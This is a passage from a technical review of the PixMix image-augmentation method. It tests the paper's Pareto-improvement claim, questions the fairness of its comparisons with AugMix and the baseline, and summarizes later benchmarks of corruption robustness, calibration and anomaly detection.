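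PixMix used fewer extra images than Outlier Exposure, which used 300,000 for CIFAR, about 16 times as many as PixMix's mixing set. PixMix also made the CIFAR classifiers slightly more accurate on clean images, while Outlier Exposure made them slightly less accurate.

### Testing the Pareto claim

PixMix beats the baseline on every score in the paper, which makes it a Pareto improvement. Hendrycks and colleagues also claim, contrary to their own tables, that every other method does worse than the baseline on something, which would make PixMix the first to improve every score.

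On CIFAR-100, AugMix also beats the baseline on every score. The full ImageNet results contain 12 scores: clean error, two for corruptions, one for renditions, two for consistency, four for calibration and two for anomaly detection. AutoAugment, AugMix and Noise2Net beat the baseline on all 12. Noise2Net is related to EDSR and also uses a disturbed network to distort training images. The summary table that introduces the claim compares PixMix only with Cutout, Mixup and CutMix, which each fail to beat the baseline on at least one measure.

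PixMix is the only method in the paper that improves on the baseline on every measure in all three collections. AugMix narrowly misses because its AUROC on CIFAR-10 is 89.2%, below the baseline's 91.9%. AutoAugment makes CIFAR classifiers slightly less consistent and easier to attack, and Noise2Net has no CIFAR scores.

PixMix is also strictly Pareto-optimal, because no rival comes close to it on ImageNet-C-bar, so none matches it on every score. How well the looser description "near Pareto-optimal" fits depends on which rivals are included. In the main ImageNet comparison, PixMix is first or tied for first on ten of the 12 scores and second on the other two, clean error and renditions. Adding the six methods from the appendix reduces its first places to six. EDSR has a slightly lower mCE (65.4 against 65.8), Noise2Net does better on renditions (57.6% against 60.1%), and PixMix drops to fifth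 on both consistency scores.

The methods that beat PixMix on some measures do poorly on others. EDSR lowers AUROC for anomaly detection to 71.7%, eight points below the baseline, and adversarial training sharply reduces accuracy on clean images. PixMix remains the best all-round choice among the methods tested, though the main comparison should have included Noise2Net.

### Was the comparison fair?

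Hendrycks and colleagues moved the noise-based methods to the appendix because training on noise can give an unfair advantage on a test that includes noise. A similar objection applies to PixMix. They describe the test sets as a measure of classifiers trained with "non-overlapping augmentations", but their code suggests that some of PixMix's augmentations do overlap with the tests. The repository lists the paper's training commands, and those for both CIFAR and ImageNet include an option called `--all-ops`. PyTorch-OOD's developers copied the original list of augmentations into a comment under the name `augmentations_all`. That list includes contrast and brightness, which are both ImageNet-C corruptions, so the option very probably turns them on. When Hendrycks and colleagues developed AugMix two years earlier, they removed contrast, brightness, colour and sharpness to avoid this overlap.

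The extra operations seem to have a small direct effect on the result. PixMix improves the contrast score by 22 points and the brightness score by 6. Excluding both corruptions from the average reduces its gain over the baseline from 12.4 points to 12.2 and does not shrink its lead over AugMix. Indirect effects are harder to rule out. Mintun and colleagues found that an augmentation can help with a corruption it only resembles, and PixMix's blending formulas alter contrast even without the extra operations. The paper includes no run without these operations and does not report whether AugMix used them, so the exact size of the advantage is unknown.

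The comparison with AugMix is a bigger concern. AugMix normally combines altered images with a consistency loss, which penalizes the network for giving different answers to different versions of the same photograph. Hendrycks and colleagues left out this loss when comparing AugMix with PixMix because it needs at least three times as much memory. This is a reasonable way to compare two sets of altered images, but it understates what AugMix can do for someone with enough memory.

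In the original AugMix experiments, which used a narrower network, the loss lowered average error on corrupted images from 39.8% to 35.9% on CIFAR-100 and from 13.1% to 11.2% on CIFAR-10. If the loss helped as much in the PixMix experiments, AugMix's error would be about 31.5% on CIFAR-100 and 10.5% on CIFAR-10. PixMix would still be ahead, but by about one point on each dataset instead of five on CIFAR-100 and three on CIFAR-10.

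On ImageNet, the full version of AugMix had an mFR of 37.4, far better than PixMix's 51.1, and a slightly lower clean error of 22.4%. Its mCE of 68.4 was still worse than PixMix's. The two sets of experiments used different training schedules, but their baselines had similar mFRs (57.2 and 58.0), so the schedules are unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 14 points. PixMix probably ranked first on consistency in the main ImageNet comparison because AugMix was run there without its consistency loss.

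Hendrycks and colleagues do not say whether the ImageNet baseline got the same 90 extra passes through the data as PixMix. It may not have, since its clean error of 23.9% is the same as that of the standard ResNet-50 in the AugMix experiments.

Comparing PixMix with Cutout gives a rough check on the effect of longer training, assuming Cutout also had the extra passes, because blanking out squares does little for robustness by itself. Cutout lowers clean error to 22.6%, the same as PixMix, so PixMix's gain in clean accuracy may come entirely from longer training. Compared with Cutout instead of the baseline, PixMix still improves mCE by 11.1 points, but its gain in AUROC falls from 6 points to 4. The CIFAR experiments avoid this problem because all of their networks trained from scratch for the same number of passes.

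Hendrycks and colleagues give no margins of error for their scores and do not report repeated runs. Mintun and colleagues, who averaged five runs per method on ImageNet-C, give margins of 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points. Differences of a few tenths, such as PixMix's lead over SIN in calibration on ImageNet-C or EDSR's lead over PixMix in mCE, are therefore too small to establish which method is better. The tables also contain at least two mistakes, though neither affects PixMix's own scores. The baseline's error under attack on CIFAR-100 is 96.5% in one table and 96.8% in others, and CutMix's 15 corruption scores on ImageNet are identical to the baseline's.

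## What later tests found and when to use PixMix

Later tests by other groups support PixMix's gains on corrupted images and in calibration. The gain in anomaly detection largely disappears with harder anomalies or different detectors, and AugMix does better than PixMix on that measure.

### A retest by the developers of a rival

Huang and colleagues trained four networks on CIFAR with PixMix and several other augmentation methods, three times each. On CIFAR-100, mCE averaged over the four networks was 50.0% for the baseline, 33.4% for AugMix and 30.3% for PixMix. PixMix beat AugMix on every network, so its advantage isn't limited to the Wide ResNet used in the original experiments. On that Wide ResNet, however, PixMix led by 2.2 points, less than half its original lead of 4.9.

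Their own method, IPMix, averaged 28.3%. It keeps PixMix's central idea but makes the mixing more varied. A fractal can cover the whole photograph or only a patch, which may be a square or a long, thin strip. IPMix can add or multiply the two pictures, or choose randomly between them at each pixel. It also builds several altered versions in parallel, averages them with random weights and blends the result with the original photograph. IPMix leaves out ordinary augmentations that overlap with ImageNet-C, so its lead does not come from such overlap, which PixMix probably had.

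IPMix's calibration depends on applying its operations side by side. When Huang and colleagues applied them one after another, mCE on CIFAR-100 fell slightly, from 28.1% to 27.4%, but calibration error rose from 3.8% to 13.5%. PixMix also applies its operations in a single sequence, which may be one reason its calibration is worse than IPMix's.

On ImageNet, they trained a ResNet-50 for 180 passes through the data. Lower is better except in the last two rows.

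| Score | Baseline | AugMix | PixMix | IPMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 23.9 | 22.6 | 22.4 | 22.2 |
| Corruptions (mCE) | 78.6 | 68.5 | 65.4 | 63.0 |
| Error on renditions | 64.0 | 61.8 | 59.8 | 57.4 |
| Consistency (mFR) | 57.7 | 52.3 | 50.8 | 48.5 |
| Calibration error, corruptions | 12.0 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 7.1 |
| Calibration error, renditions | 19.9 | 13.1 | 12.3 | 7.0 |
| Calibration error, ImageNet-A | 47.0 | 43.5 | 44.0 | 30.0 |
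| Accuracy on ImageNet-A | 2.2 | 3.8 | 5.9 | 6.6 |
| Anomaly detection on ImageNet-O | 16.2 | 17.4 | 17.3 | 18.2 |

ImageNet-A consists of photographs that an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassifies, and ImageNet-O consists of photographs of unfamiliar objects that the same model confidently classifies as familiar ones. The ImageNet-O score is the area under the precision-recall curve, an alternative to AUROC.

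PixMix beats the baseline on all nine scores, but so does AugMix. IPMix beats PixMix on all nine, so PixMix is not Pareto-optimal in this comparison. Researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, and the table has no margins of error, so the 0.1-point difference in calibration on corruptions means little. IPMix's 2.4-point lead in mCE is more convincing, because IPMix also won on all four CIFAR-100 networks.

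### Harder anomalies and other detectors

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared about 40 anomaly detection methods on common test sets. For ImageNet, it used two collections of near-OOD images, which are hard to tell from the training classes. One contains 49,000 images from 980 classes of a larger version of ImageNet, and the other contains 5,879 hand-picked images. The far-OOD images, which are easier to tell apart from the training classes, came from a nature photography site, a texture collection and a general photo collection. None of the sets consists of random noise or computer-generated blobs.

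They tested each network with several detectors. MSP, the simplest, treats low confidence as a sign of an anomaly. ReAct first limits unusually strong signals inside the network, while ASH removes many of the network's internal signals and rescales the rest. None of the three requires retraining the network. The table gives AUROC for near-OOD and then far-OOD images.

| Training | Accuracy | MSP | ReAct | ASH |
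|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 76.18 | 76.02 / 85.23 | 77.38 / 93.67 | 78.17 / 95.74 |
| AugMix | 77.63 | 77.49 / 86.67 | 79.94 / 93.70 | 82.16 / 96.05 |
| PixMix | 77.44 | 76.86 / 85.63 | 79.12 / 91.59 | 78.92 / 92.17 |

With MSP, PixMix gains less than a point on either group, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues reported a six-point gain on ImageNet. Most of the difference probably comes from the choice of anomalies, since these tests leave out the noise and blobs that probably produced much of the original gain.

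The choice of detector has a much larger effect than PixMix. Switching the baseline network from MSP to ASH raises far-OOD AUROC by 10.5 points. Adding PixMix lowers ASH's score from 95.74% to 92.17%. One likely reason is that ASH and ReAct depend on patterns in a network's internal signals, which PixMix training may change.

AugMix beats PixMix and at least matches the baseline in every column. Its accuracy of 77.63% matches the published result for the full version, which includes the consistency loss that Hendrycks and colleagues left out of their comparison. That loss may therefore help with anomaly detection too.

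PixMix lowered both accuracy and near-OOD detection on ImageNet-200, a set of 200 ImageNet classes on which Zhang and colleagues trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, three times per method. Accuracy fell from 86.37% to 85.79%, and near-OOD AUROC fell from 83.34% to 82.15% with MSP and from 82.38% to 81.36% with ASH. The baseline's accuracy and MSP score varied by less than 0.1 points between runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the drops. PixMix is therefore not a Pareto improvement in this setting. These networks were trained from scratch for 100 passes through the data, while the original ImageNet experiments started with a trained network and trained it for 90 more. PixMix may need the longer training, or a larger network, to raise accuracy.

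Zhang and colleagues also ran full-spectrum tests, in which the normal images include corrupted photographs, renditions and newly collected photographs of the known classes. A good detector should flag an unknown animal but not a blurry photograph of a known one. PixMix helps classifiers recognize damaged images, but its effect in this test depended on the detector. With MSP, near-OOD AUROC rose from 60.79% to 62.51% and far-OOD AUROC from 72.32% to 73.47%. With GradNorm, a detector based on the network's gradients, far-OOD AUROC fell from 83.49% to 70.00%. AugMix outscored PixMix with all three detectors tested, on both near-OOD and far-OOD images.

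### Accuracy and anomaly detection

In *One Model, Many Behaviors* (January 2026), Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger extended the comparison to 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet in different ways. They tested each network with 21 detectors on eight sets of anomalies, including handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and artificial images that mimic faults such as sensor failures. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy on ordinary photographs. The false alarm rate is the share of normal images that a detector flags as anomalous when set to catch 95% of anomalies, averaged over all detectors and anomaly sets.

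| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 76.19 | 3.62 | 42.05 |
| AugMix | 77.63 | 1.88 | 40.78 |
| PRIME | 76.99 | 2.79 | 44.04 |
| PixMix, 90 passes | 77.43 | 1.49 | 44.60 |
| PixMix, 180 passes | 78.18 | 2.19 | 46.45 |
| Mixup | 77.55 | 20.40 | 52.89 |
| CutMix | 78.62 | 18.79 | 58.89 |
| TorchVision's newer recipe | 80.92 | 41.27 | 62.90 |
| Adversarial training (limit 2/255) | 69.13 | 4.80 | 58.99 |

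PRIME is a later augmentation method that applies highly varied random transformations. TorchVision, a widely used image library, has a newer training recipe that combines Mixup, CutMix and several other techniques.

At 90 passes, PixMix has the second-lowest calibration error of all 56 networks, behind only a network that had mild adversarial training. On anomaly detection, its false-alarm rate is 2.5 points higher than the baseline's. That difference is small compared with the variation between detectors and test sets, but there is no sign of the large improvement reported in the original paper.

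Doubling the training from 90 to 180 passes makes PixMix more accurate but worse at everything else in the table. Its average AUROC also falls, from 88.07% to 87.29%. This fits a wider pattern that Krumpl and colleagues call "rise-then-fall". Among networks less accurate than the baseline, more accurate ones tend to detect anomalies better, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Among networks more accurate than the baseline, the correlation is slightly negative, at −0.08, which is too weak to predict much from accuracy about how well any particular network will do.

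The decline seems to come from how modern training changes a network's internal representations of images. Krumpl and colleagues found that Mixup, CutMix and TorchVision's newer recipe compress these representations into a smaller range, which puts normal images and anomalies closer together. With ReAct, the false alarm rate on nature photographs rises from 16.75% for the baseline to 40.46% for Mixup and 88.55% for the TorchVision recipe. The study did not examine PixMix's representations, so its milder decline could have a different cause.

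How well a detector suits a network matters more than the average quality of either. In their analysis, the combination of network and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, while the network alone explained 10% and the detector alone 7%. The kind of anomaly explained 34%. A claim that PixMix "improves anomaly detection" is therefore incomplete unless it names the detector and the kind of anomaly.

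### Do these tests measure safety?

Such tests might also mainly measure how capable a model is. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues, including Hendrycks, combined models' results on general tests into a single capability score and found that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with it. Developers can therefore present ordinary progress in capability as progress in safety.

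The concern applies only partly to PixMix. CutMix is more accurate than PixMix in Krumpl's table, but its calibration error is about 12 times that of PixMix at 90 passes, so good calibration is clearly not just a by-product of accuracy. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC across all 56 networks was also close to zero, at 0.04. But these networks share one architecture and one training collection. Some earlier studies that compared different architectures found that more accurate models were better at detecting anomalies, so part of the progress in anomaly detection may come from better models in general.

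### Successors and other uses

Several newer methods also use fractals. DiffuseMix blends a photograph with a version made by an image generator, then lays a fractal over the result. S²-FracMix (Islam and colleagues, June 2026) adds fractals only to patches that contain visually prominent parts of the image. It gives the fractal a weight of 0.2, rotates the prominent area, blurs the rest of the patch and blends the enlarged patch back into the photograph. *InstructMixup* (Islam, Mahmood and colleagues, July 2026) added a step in which a generative model changes the texture, lighting or style of each patch. The method makes these edits before training and discards any that a separate classifier no longer assigns to the right class.

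They argue that PixMix and similar methods cover up real content by spreading fractals over the whole image, which makes training images too unlike real ones. The loss of accuracy on ImageNet-200 is consistent with this. But PixMix raised accuracy on the full ImageNet in every test above, so the benefits there outweigh any harm.

PixMix has also been used beyond classification. *ColMix* (2023) uses a modified version to train detectors that locate objects in aerial photographs. Its main technique pastes pieces of images into collages so that each training picture contains more objects, but this makes the detector more sensitive to unfamiliar conditions. The paper adds PixMix to offset that weakness, either during the same training run or in a second stage.

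### When to use PixMix

PixMix is most useful for a small or medium-sized convolutional network trained on labelled images, when the expected damage resembles noise and people will rely on the network's confidence. The corruption results hold on five architectures, and Krumpl independently confirmed the calibration gain on ordinary photographs. IPMix is worth trying first because it did better in direct comparisons and computes its own fractals, which avoids the copyright problem with PixMix's downloaded art.

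If blur is the main concern, AugMix is a better choice than PixMix. If there is enough memory to train with its consistency loss, AugMix also gives steadier predictions and better anomaly detection. Combining several augmentation methods is risky. When Huang and colleagues combined Mixup, CutMix and AugMix on CIFAR-100, clean error rose from 21.3% to 23.4% and calibration error from 14.6% to 25.6%, while performance on corrupted images did not improve.

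Adversarial training is the appropriate defence against deliberate attacks, but training against changes of up to 2/255 lowers ImageNet accuracy by seven points and raises the false alarm rate by 17 points. So it makes sense only where attacks are a realistic threat.

For anomaly detection, a developer should choose a detector before changing the training. On the baseline network, ReAct's far-OOD AUROC is more than eight points higher than MSP's, and ReAct adds almost no computing time. ASH scores higher but can be much slower. AugMix with ASH had the best near-OOD result on ImageNet in Zhang's comparison, at 82.16%. Outlier Exposure is an option when the developer has examples similar to the expected anomalies. On CIFAR-100 it raised near-OOD AUROC from 80.27% to 88.30%, though its training images closely resembled one of the test sets. For networks already trained with strong augmentation,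 Krumpl and colleagues recommend detectors that use distances or statistics of internal signals, because these are less sensitive to the training method.

A large pre-trained model may make the choice of augmentation less important. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on top of DINOv2, a model that had learned from a huge number of unlabelled images. This model beat a network of the same design trained only on ImageNet in accuracy and in every anomaly detection test, but they did not add PixMix to it. There is also little evidence about PixMix on vision transformers, a newer type of network. Krumpl and colleagues tested four vision transformers trained without PixMix and found the same weak link between accuracy and anomaly detection.

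Before adopting PixMix, developers should train a baseline for the same number of passes, so that gains from longer training are not credited to the fractals. They should report results for each kind of image damage separately and measure calibration on both damaged and clean images. They should also test anomaly detection with the detector the product will use, on unfamiliar objects that its users are likely to photograph.
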